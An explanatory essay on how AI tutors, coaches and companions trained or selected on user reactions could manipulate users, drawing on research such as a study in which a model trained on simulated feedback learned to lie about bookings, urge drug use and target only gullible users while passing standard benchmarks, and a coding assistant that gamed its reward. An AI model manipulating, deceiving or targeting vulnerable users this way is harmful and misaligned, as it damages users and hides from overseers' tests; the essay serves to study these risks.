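# Could AI tutors, coaches and companions manipulate users toward outcomes their developers prefer?

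## What would it mean for an AI tutor, coach or companion to manipulate its user?

An AI intermediary is an AI tutor, coach, companion or adviser through which a person learns, decides or tries to change. Some are dedicated products, such as a language tutor or a companion app, and others are general chatbots used for the same help. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its review of a faulty ChatGPT update, that people had begun to use the chatbot for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The companies behind these systems stand to gain from what their users believe, buy and do. The worry is that the prospect of gain could shape the help people get without their knowing it.

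### The user, the operator and the developer

Suppose Dana pays monthly for a coaching app because she wants to run regularly and to work out whether to leave her job. The small firm that sells the app pays a larger company for access to the language model behind it. The firm also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that Dana never sees. Dana is the user, the small firm is the operator and the larger company is the developer. One company can be both operator and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, uses "operator" and "user" in the same sense, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls operators "developers".

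Most of the time the user, operator and developer want the same thing, since an app that doesn't help anyone loses its subscribers, but at particular moments their interests differ. If Dana runs without prompting after six months, the best thing for her may be to cancel. The operator would rather she renewed or moved to the premium plan, and a developer that charges by use earns more if she keeps chatting. A developer-preferred outcome is a user's belief, habit, value or purchase that benefits the developer or operator, whether or not it also benefits the user. Many of these outcomes are harmless, such as Dana's running habit, which counts as one if happy customers bring in new ones.

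Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that a person's dealings with a machine always involve a third actor, the people or organisation that built it. Askell and colleagues openly describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and in the same document they ask the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If the company's commercial success conflicts with the user's interests, the user has little means of seeing how the company resolved the conflict.

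### Five kinds of influence

Suppose Dana types that she is thinking of cancelling. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of influence the reply could use. The messages in the table are invented.

| Kind of influence | How it works | A message Dana might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject | "You ran on nine of the last twelve planned days, up from four when you joined. A free running log might do as well, if the log is the part you use." |
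| Manipulation | Bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning | "You told me you always give up on things. Is this another one?" |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief; a special case of manipulation | "Nine in ten people who cancel stop running within a month." (The firm has no such figures.) |
| Coercion | Forcibly narrows the person's options, for instance by a threat | "Renew today, or your employer gets your notes about leaving." |
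| Nudging | Rearranges the options without removing any | "I've selected the annual plan for you. Tap here to change it or to cancel." |

The manipulative message makes no false claim. It uses something Dana confided to make her ashamed of quitting. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who mentions real recent crashes to keep another person off a plane. Checking the coach's facts would therefore catch the invented statistic but miss the shaming. The threat, by contrast, leaves Dana's reasoning intact but gives her only bad options.

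Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, which applies pressure without tricking anyone. If all influence that bypasses reason counts, then showing people graphic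 pictures of what smoking does to the body is manipulation, and so is dressing up for a job interview.

Nudges are the most actively disputed case. Their defenders reply that options have to be presented in some way, since a surgeon must give the odds as either survival or death, and one plan or another must come first on the screen. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Similarly, Dana's app must list its plans in some order, but that does not justify choosing an order to exploit her inattention.

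One influential account treats concealment as essential to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this account to AI, defining manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. It is clearer to call this covert steering and distinguish it from manipulation, because each can occur without the other. If the operator has told the model to favour the premium plan, Dana may get accurate reasons for upgrading that she can check, but not know why the model mentions the premium plan and not the free running club nearby. By contrast, the guilt trip about cancelling is manipulation without covert steering, because its aim is obvious.

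### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the shaming message works, and Dana stays, runs all winter and ends up healthier. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count a process harm, meaning damage to her autonomy or to the integrity of her decision-making. An outcome harm is damage that follows from what the person comes to believe or do. It can occur without manipulation. In their example, an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. Outcome harm also depends heavily on the individual. Advice to track calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

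One view is that manipulation always counts against an act, even when the result is good, though other considerations can outweigh it. The encyclopedia considers a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Most people would excuse the friend, but most would also think it better if the friend had found an honest way to do it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disagrees and holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because small non-rational influences smooth ordinary social life. But his definition is broad enough to include soothing a person's insecurities to make a conversation easier, which is quite different from a firm shaming a customer out of cancelling. The firm is also harder to excuse than the friend, because it profits from the renewal.

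The two harms also call for different measurements. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, how often a model tries manipulative tactics, as a stand-in for process harm. They use efficacy, how far people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to the model, as a stand-in for outcome harm. Testers can estimate propensity by reading what a model writes, but they need human participants to measure efficacy, and a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the person was harmed.

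### How a company trains a chatbot

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer has a model predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text. Carroll and colleagues note that the collection includes novels and web pages in which people manipulate one another, so a model can learn manipulative language before anyone trains it for a particular role.

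The developer next trains the model on example responses, which OpenAI describes as ideal answers written by humans or by existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several measures. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

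People cannot score every answer by hand, so developers often train a second model on human judgements to predict which response people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, can be a further signal. If one possible reply tells Dana she is ready to manage alone and another warmly pleads with her to stay, the weight given to each signal can affect which reply scores higher. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely in her conversation and in others like it, but the score does not record why people liked it.

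### Three routes from the company to the user

The most direct route is the system prompt, where the operator might write, "When a user mentions cancelling, remind them of past failures." Such an instruction takes effect at once and needs no training. After OpenAI's faulty update, an edit to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the problem, while restoring the previous model took about a day. Outsiders often cannot read these instructions. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chatbot, but other labs keep theirs private.

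Manipulation can also result from the choice of user-response signal, which is any measured reaction that a company uses to train or select a system, such as a click, a rating, time spent or a renewed subscription. The operator of Dana's app could use such a signal without training anything, by giving half its customers one version of the coach and half another, then keeping the version with more renewals. That version may have won because it gave better advice or because it left people doubting that they could cope alone, and the renewal figures would look the same in both cases. OpenAI did not set out to make its model sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But its faulty update included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the company's early assessment was that this signal, together with other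 changes, may have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

The remaining route is through the values and defaults that a developer trains into the model. These affect how readily it agrees, how it responds when a user wants to quit and what it presents as a good life. They carry over to every product built on the model unless an operator overrides them. Training can also have effects the developer did not plan. Askell and colleagues give the example of training a model always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person. The model might generalise from that rule to a general tendency to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Similarly, a developer might reward a model for encouraging students to persist with homework, and end up with a coach that treats cancelling a subscription as a lapse and tries to talk users out of it.

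Only the system prompt route requires intent to steer, because someone has to have the aim and write it down. The other two can serve a deliberate plan, but they can also produce an outcome the developer prefers without anyone having planned it. Many philosophical accounts treat manipulation as intentional, so they would not count much of what a badly chosen signal could produce. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs in terms of how they are likely to influence people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) still requires intention but allows it to be inferred from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or foreseeable effects, and this last standard is close to negligence. Carroll and colleagues discuss what intent in an AI system could mean, but insist that the idea does not absolve designers. Intent affects how much to blame the firm, but it makes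 little difference to what the shaming does to Dana. A firm can also no longer call the result an accident if it discovers that its renewal figures reward self-doubt and keeps using them.

### Why tutors, coaches and companions are a special case

People rarely tell advertisers or search engines, which also influence them, as much as they tell an AI tutor, coach or companion. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report that people disclose sensitive information to AI applications for convenience, often because the systems' human-like manner encourages trust. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins confiding in it for emotional support. That tutor may come with neither the confidentiality a therapist's client expects nor the safeguards schools need because a teacher could easily exploit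 a pupil. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that knowing about someone's history of burnout makes it possible to give them better reasons for taking a break, while knowing that someone is anxious makes fearmongering more effective.

Users also come back, so a system can adjust to their replies over many conversations and move them in steps too small to notice. No human reviews most of these conversations. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from 2023 and 2024 for Character.AI, a platform for AI companions. The platform received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and its sessions lasted four times as long on average as those with ChatGPT. The paper adds that much of what scientists know about how people respond to computers comes from single-session experiments, which are a poor guide to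 a relationship that lasts a year.

People also tend to defer to a tutor, because they cannot yet judge the subject themselves. The scrutiny that makes rational persuasion safe is therefore weakest where they need it most. A confident tone weakens it further, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may favour such a tone even when the content is wrong.

Finally, the user expects to be changed. A tutor that leaves a student's beliefs as they were has failed, so a rule that treated all deliberate influence as manipulation would condemn teaching. Carroll and colleagues make this point about software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, and they note that a person can meaningfully consent to such influence. Dana consented to becoming a runner, but not clearly to becoming someone who feels unable to run without a subscription. Her consent at sign-up doesn't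 provide the criteria needed to tell those changes apart. Asking her later is of limited help because, as Kirk and colleagues stress, the interaction itself shifts people's preferences and judgement. After a year of coaching, the coach has partly shaped the five-star rating Dana gives it.

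## Why can training on user reactions lead to manipulation nobody intended?

A system scored on users' reactions can raise its score either by serving users better or by changing them so that they react more favourably. Training can lead the system to change users even if everyone at the company would object.

### How changing the user raises the score

Let $s_t$ stand for Dana's state at session $t$, which includes what she believes, how confident she feels and how much she leans on her coach. Let $a_t$ be what the coach does in that session, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ the reaction the developer can expect to measure, such as the probability of a thumbs-up. Over $T$ sessions, training on user reactions searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total:

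$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The total also depends on what *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) calls a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Each reply therefore affects the total through both Dana's reaction today and the state she comes back in. If she reacts better in some states than in others, moving her into one of the better states raises $J$, and the formula has no term for whether that state is good for her.

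In an invented example, Dana approves of 60% of her sessions with a coach that simply helps her. Suppose the coach instead uses the first session to encourage dependence, say by hinting that she can't judge her own progress. This puts her off slightly, so her approval rate for that session drops to 55%. But she comes to feel she needs the coach, and her approval rate rises to 75% in every later session. A learning algorithm that counts only the first session will avoid encouraging dependence. Over two sessions, however, encouraging dependence yields 1.30 expected approvals, compared with 1.20 for simply helping, and over ten sessions it yields 7.30, compared with 6.00. If the sessions go on indefinitely, even an algorithm that discounts the future steeply will favour dependence, as long as it counts each session more than a quarter as much as the one before.

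Good teaching can follow the same pattern, since a tutor who sets a hard exercise loses some approval today and gains it back once the student can do more. Scoring one session at a time would remove the incentive to create dependence, but also the incentive to set the hard exercise. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that training over long horizons gives recommender systems, which choose what to show people, a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

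### Why a short horizon may not remove the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early description of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call changing the audience a form of cheating, which is possible because the designers specified the goal but not the permitted means. They add that training on human feedback has the same weakness, since a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing them.

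They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour, for instance because training counts only the immediate reward. They tested how well such an incentive stays hidden with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore defect, and nearly all learners did so under ordinary training.

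Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own training still counted only the current round. But in large populations, many learners ended up cooperating, because those that happened to cooperate had better scores when the outer loop compared them.

Even without an outer loop, a learner that gave no weight to the future settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with another standard method. Most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperative moves, so they coincided with rewards that the earlier moves had earned. Similarly, a coach that usually encourages dependence will mostly talk to users who are already dependent, and its data will show encouragement alongside high approval.

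The same paper includes a toy news recommender with simulated readers, whose interest in a topic grew whenever the recommender showed it to them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's accuracy improve faster and readers' interests drift further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the simulated readers were programmed to drift, the experiment provides evidence about learning algorithms but little evidence about real readers.

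### Choosing between versions of a product

Companies also run outer loops when they A/B test, comparing versions of a product side by side, as the operator of Dana's app could. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that keeping only the updates that improve retention is a form of evolutionary optimisation. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, since the company adopts an update if retention rises and otherwise does nothing. Retention is measured over weeks, so selecting for it can bring back an incentive that training on single sessions had hidden. A developer that scored Dana's coach one session at a time would train it away from encouraging dependence, but an operator comparing two versions over ten sessions would pick the one that encourages it.

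The post concedes that this pressure is weak, because each test yields only one bit of information, whether to adopt or reject a change. Its author doubted that such tests had played a major role in shaping models so far. But a test can still decide a particular launch. After A/B tests of a 2025 model showed that users kept coming back, OpenAI overruled staff who had raised concerns about the model's tone, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

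A company can also select every message for engagement. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second model to predict which replies would keep users engaged. The chatbot drafted several replies, four in one set of tests, and the app showed the user the one that the second model scored highest. The company did not use reinforcement learning or change the chatbot itself. Conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

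Those gains don't show that anyone was manipulated, since users may have found the replies more entertaining. But in its simplest version, the measure counted a reply as engaging only if the user sent another message, so the last reply before a user left always counted as a failure. If Dana's coach told her to close the app and go for a run, and she did, the reply would get the same mark as one that bored her into leaving.

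### Manipulating only the users on whom it works

Manipulation can also raise approval within a single session if the system tries it only on users who respond well to it. Suppose 2% of users do, and their approval rises from 0.3 to 0.9 when they are manipulated. The other 98% dislike it, and their approval falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Behaviour | Approval among the 2% | Approval among the 98% | Average approval |
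|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates nobody | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| Manipulates only the 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |

Manipulating everyone lowers the average by 0.38, which any company would notice. If the system manipulates only the 2%, the average rises by 0.012, which would look like a slightly better product on a dashboard, if it showed up at all. The system has to tell the groups apart, because if it manipulated all of the 2% but also more than about 3% of the others, the losses would exceed the gains. Telling them apart may not be hard for a system that people confide in.

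### When users find out too late

The users in these examples never learn that anything is wrong, but *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of a user who does learn, slowly. A platform offers her one product at a time, each either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something hides their faults for a while, as easy early wins do in a mobile game. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$, so it lasts $1/\rho$ on average, and only then can the user find out that the product is bad.

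The customer knows that some products are glossy and revises her beliefs sensibly. But she doesn't realise that the platform can tell which products are glossy because it has watched similar customers. In equilibrium, the platform charges exactly what she believes a product is worth.

For example, suppose she gives each of two products an even chance of being good and thinks half of all bad products are glossy. The platform can see that the first is glossy, and therefore bad, and that the second is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good to two in three. If the gloss never wore off, the platform would still earn more by offering the first. She would never get bad news about it, so her confidence and the price would both climb from 0.50 towards 0.67, even though the product is worthless. The second product has a one-in-three chance of producing bad news, after which she would pay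 nothing for it.

If the gloss wears off quickly, the glossy product soon disappoints her, so the platform earns more by steering her to the other one. The platform's extra knowledge therefore helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it lasts, but raises profits in both cases. When gloss lasts long enough, adding products can make users even worse off, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one.

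If the same holds for advice, a lot depends on how soon a user can discover that it was bad. Dana will know within the hour if her coach gives her wrong directions to a race, but she may need years to find out that she should have left her job, or that language lessons that felt productive taught her little.

The result also assumes that the user does not treat every departure from the product she rated highest as a sign of manipulation. If she did, Acemoglu and colleagues note, the platform could not use its knowledge at all. They think the assumption is realistic because most people do not understand how much platforms can infer.

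### What has to be true for training to produce manipulation

This can happen only if there is a way to raise the signal without serving the user, and real signals have had this flaw. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these as they were leaving, so the training rewarded goodbyes. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Chai's measure, by contrast, penalised the last reply before a user left.

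*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining the coding assistant Composer on its users' reactions as often as every five hours. The training data at first left out any attempt in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving, but they acknowledge that a higher score means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. They caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, when the model was making fewer and fewer edits. Manipulation aimed at 2% of users might not cause such a visible decline.

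A model also has to produce manipulative behaviour before training can reinforce it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or training, or by chance. A language model is more likely to find such behaviour than their toy learners, since its pre-training text contains a great deal of human manipulation. Slow strategies are harder to find, because the reward for making Dana dependent arrives sessions after the remark that led to it. Composer's developers found the signal noisy even when feedback arrived within an hour. Training is therefore more likely to produce manipulation that is rewarded within one conversation than manipulation that slowly builds dependence. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues as evidence that models trained on users' reactions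 learn to game those reactions.

Finally, other parts of the reward may outweigh the gain. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.50 whenever the coach encourages dependence. Over two sessions, encouraging dependence now scores less than not doing so, 0.80 against 1.20. Over ten sessions it still scores more, 6.80 against 6.00, so a penalty that works in short tests can fail in a long relationship. The balance can also shift by accident. OpenAI believes that the changes in its faulty ChatGPT update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When scores are added together, enough love reactions can make up for a less helpful reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests pursuing love reactions only among replies that already score highly for helpfulness.

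### Reputation and competition

A company that manipulates its customers risks losing them to a rival, which restrains companies when customers can tell what happened. The strongest formal case for relying on rivals comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). It shows that a user who consults several imperfectly aligned providers can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, if some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to her own. For example, if one coaching firm profits from gym memberships and another from running shoes, their biases may cancel out. But every subscription business wants its users to keep subscribing, and no weighting cancels a bias that all the providers share.

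*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result under a related condition. When competing providers can tailor their behaviour to each user, every user does nearly as well as a benchmark set by what all the providers know. When they must treat everyone alike, the market can settle into a state where the AI systems tell users almost nothing useful. Personalisation made it possible to target the 2%, but it protects users in this model because providers commit to how they will converse and users then choose among them. Dana can't choose a coach based on its cancellation policy if she can't find out what that policy is.

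Competition for people's time can make services more addictive even when users understand what they are choosing. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models services that can make themselves less worth joining but harder to put down. When users have time to spare, competition makes services less addictive, because a user can easily do without any one of them. When time is scarce, competition makes them more addictive, because each service gains by taking hours from the others. A service that earns only a fixed price, however much people use it, has no incentive to be addictive. Dana's monthly fee is close to this case, though the operator still needs her to renew.

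In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of competition by training two small language models on whichever sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts a simulated audience preferred. Misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates stayed low. One model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, and its rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's social media disinformation fell. Real people also preferred a trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the simulated customers never used what they bought, so the experiment shows the effects of competition only when misleading customers can't damage a seller's reputation.

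Caring about reputation doesn't guarantee honest answers either. Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on a user's question as it does in its advertising. The user doesn't know how reliable it really is on that topic. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those. Suppose Dana expects to run a marathon in five hours and the assistant's best estimate is four and a half. She is less likely to check if it tells her four and three-quarters. If she checked every answer equally often, the company would do best by exaggerating instead, and no pattern of checking makes complete honesty its best policy.

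Users can protect themselves to some extent if they know what to expect. In the model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who correctly anticipate how sycophantic an assistant is discount its advice by the right amount on average, while people who underestimate its sycophancy don't discount the advice enough.

Some manipulation also pleases the people it affects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers lack an incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and keep using their products. In the targeting example, the manipulated 2% have an approval rate of 0.9, against 0.6 for everyone else. Their ratings would make the coach look better to anyone choosing one by its reviews.

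## Has training on user reactions made chatbots manipulative?

Researchers have produced manipulative models by training them on the approval of simulated users, including manipulation that targeted only the 2% of users on whom it worked. The evidence from real products is weaker. Companies that trained or selected chatbots based on user reactions got longer conversations and warmer replies, and in one case a model so flattering that its developer withdrew it within a week.

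### Training a model on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to win the approval of simulated users. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training.

Each round began with a batch of opening situations, such as a user asking for help with a gambling problem. Another model had written about 128,000 of these in advance, so no situation was repeated. Llama answered, and in two of the four settings the simulated user could write back and get another answer. A model playing the user then rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up, labelled the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down and discarded the rest. They then updated Llama to make replies like the thumbs-up examples more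 likely and those like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a rating of each reply on its own, which a thumbs-up button can supply. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, and companies rarely get such comparisons from their users.

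The training loop did not directly reward harm, so the model could learn harmful behaviour only if random variation produced a slightly more manipulative reply and the simulated user rated it higher. Williams and colleagues did not assume this would happen, because Llama's initial replies were almost all unproblematic, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

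| Setting | A reply after training | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A chef who has promised to stay off heroin is tempted to use it before a critic's visit. The model calls this a great idea. | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | The restaurant's booking system returns an error. The model tells a couple it has reserved their anniversary table. | 2.91 | 8.28 |
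| Advice on actions | A transplant patient is tempted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The model suggests taking a break. | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | A user asks whether real change requires violence. The model agrees and holds up Stalin as an example. | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These ratings come from the simulated users, so they measure how well each strategy was rewarded, not how much harm it did. To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the conversations, and problematic behaviour rose in all four settings. In the advice setting, they also counted how often the simulated user took the risky action. This became much more common, partly because the chatbot left out the bad consequences.

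Some of the behaviour carried over to situations outside the training. The model trained on advice consistently lied about bookings, although it had not been trained on them, and its average rating there was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the untrained model. But the model trained on bookings got slightly lower ratings in therapy conversations than the untrained model.

### How the model learned to target 2% of users

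In those runs every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the model could win their approval by behaving harmfully. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many real people would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged in something they know is bad for them. So they mixed gameable users with others who rewarded sound advice. Before each reply the model read notes about the user, similar to the memory a chatbot keeps between conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and the others as independent.

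Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating everyone else appropriately. In one example, a restaurant owner named Mateo asks for help because he keeps shouting at his staff and his wife. The model offers to help him explore the causes of his anger if the notes describe him as willing to do so, but it tells him to shout more often and with more passion if they describe him as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible.

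A company might not notice the problem from its ratings. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, training raised the average rating from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the rest. Across the whole population, the average would go from 6.74 to 7.13, with nearly nine-tenths of the gain coming from users the model treated well. The model trained only on gameable users got an average rating of 1.42 from the others, which any company would notice.

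Describing users as gullible might have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in populations where half the users were gameable. The model learned to target users whose notes showed they liked red, but not those who preferred blue, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. It could also tell the two groups apart without notes, from differences in their first message or in how they responded to its first reply. It made more mistakes when the differences were subtle or appeared only in the user's second message. In those conditions, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users were harmful.

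When half of all users are gameable, a model can misjudge a fifth of the rest and still gain approval overall. When only 2% are gameable, the same error rate would probably lose far more approval than the targeting gained. Williams and colleagues expect error rates to depend on the mix of users. The evidence for targeting a minority as small as 2% therefore comes from a model that had clear notes about who was gameable. Chatbots with memory also keep notes on their users, but those notes are unlikely to label a real user so plainly.

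The team's forum post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of gameable conversations in the training data matters more than their share. For example, a model can learn to talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If the argument is right, a service with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough of these conversations from far fewer than 2% of its users.

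### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution depend on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

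| Model | Sycophancy on quiz answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained model. The model that talked people into risky actions scored better than the untrained one on every test. These tests use quiz questions and half-finished sentences, and none of their prompts resembles a message from a vulnerable user described in the notes as gullible.

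In the comments on the team's forum post, one of the post's authors guessed that adding such notes to the test prompts would make the scores much worse. The author also thought a company could afford to run periodic tests against every user's stored notes, and that this would catch some but probably not all harmful behaviour. Outsiders would struggle to do the same because they don't know which kinds of conversation a model was trained on.

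### The reasoning behind the replies

To see how a trained model would justify its replies, Williams and colleagues had a therapy model write out its reasoning before each one, in a scratchpad hidden from the user. The model had been trained on a population in which 10% of users were gameable. One simulated user, Pedro, has been off methamphetamine for three days and fears losing his job if he can't stay awake. When the notes about him marked him as gameable, the model wrote that it must "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned to leave out the consequences of his addiction and then told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to remind him of the danger and suggest alternatives.

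The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user. In one test, the researchers told the model that thousands of doctors were certain that taking methamphetamine would kill the user painfully. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug anyway. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. The model had not used a scratchpad during training, so the training had never directly rewarded these justifications. The same model answered no when asked in general terms whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable.

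Explicit plans to harm users with no appeal to their well-being were rare. A company that searched a model's reasoning for admissions of bad intent would have found mostly expressions of concern. But this part of the study gives examples rather than counts. The researchers repeatedly asked the model to justify its motives, in what they call a very extreme prompt, because milder prompts produced vague answers. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its reply.

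### Two countermeasures and how they backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to keep the model safe by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. The therapy model trained this way scored 0.04 on toxicity, a third of the untrained model's score, while still encouraging vulnerable users to hurt themselves.

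The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful training conversations. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm from 1 to 5, and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version reliably prevented it, and filtering failed for different reasons in different settings.

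The filter recognised most of the harmful therapy and politics conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. In a forum post, the team suggests that the model extrapolated from the conversations that passed. Among those, slightly harmful replies earned better ratings than harmless ones, and the model became more harmful until the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Suppose a filter removed every message telling Dana that she would fail without her coach but kept messages that only hinted at it. If the hints earned better ratings than plain encouragement, training could still lead to the message the filter was meant to prevent.

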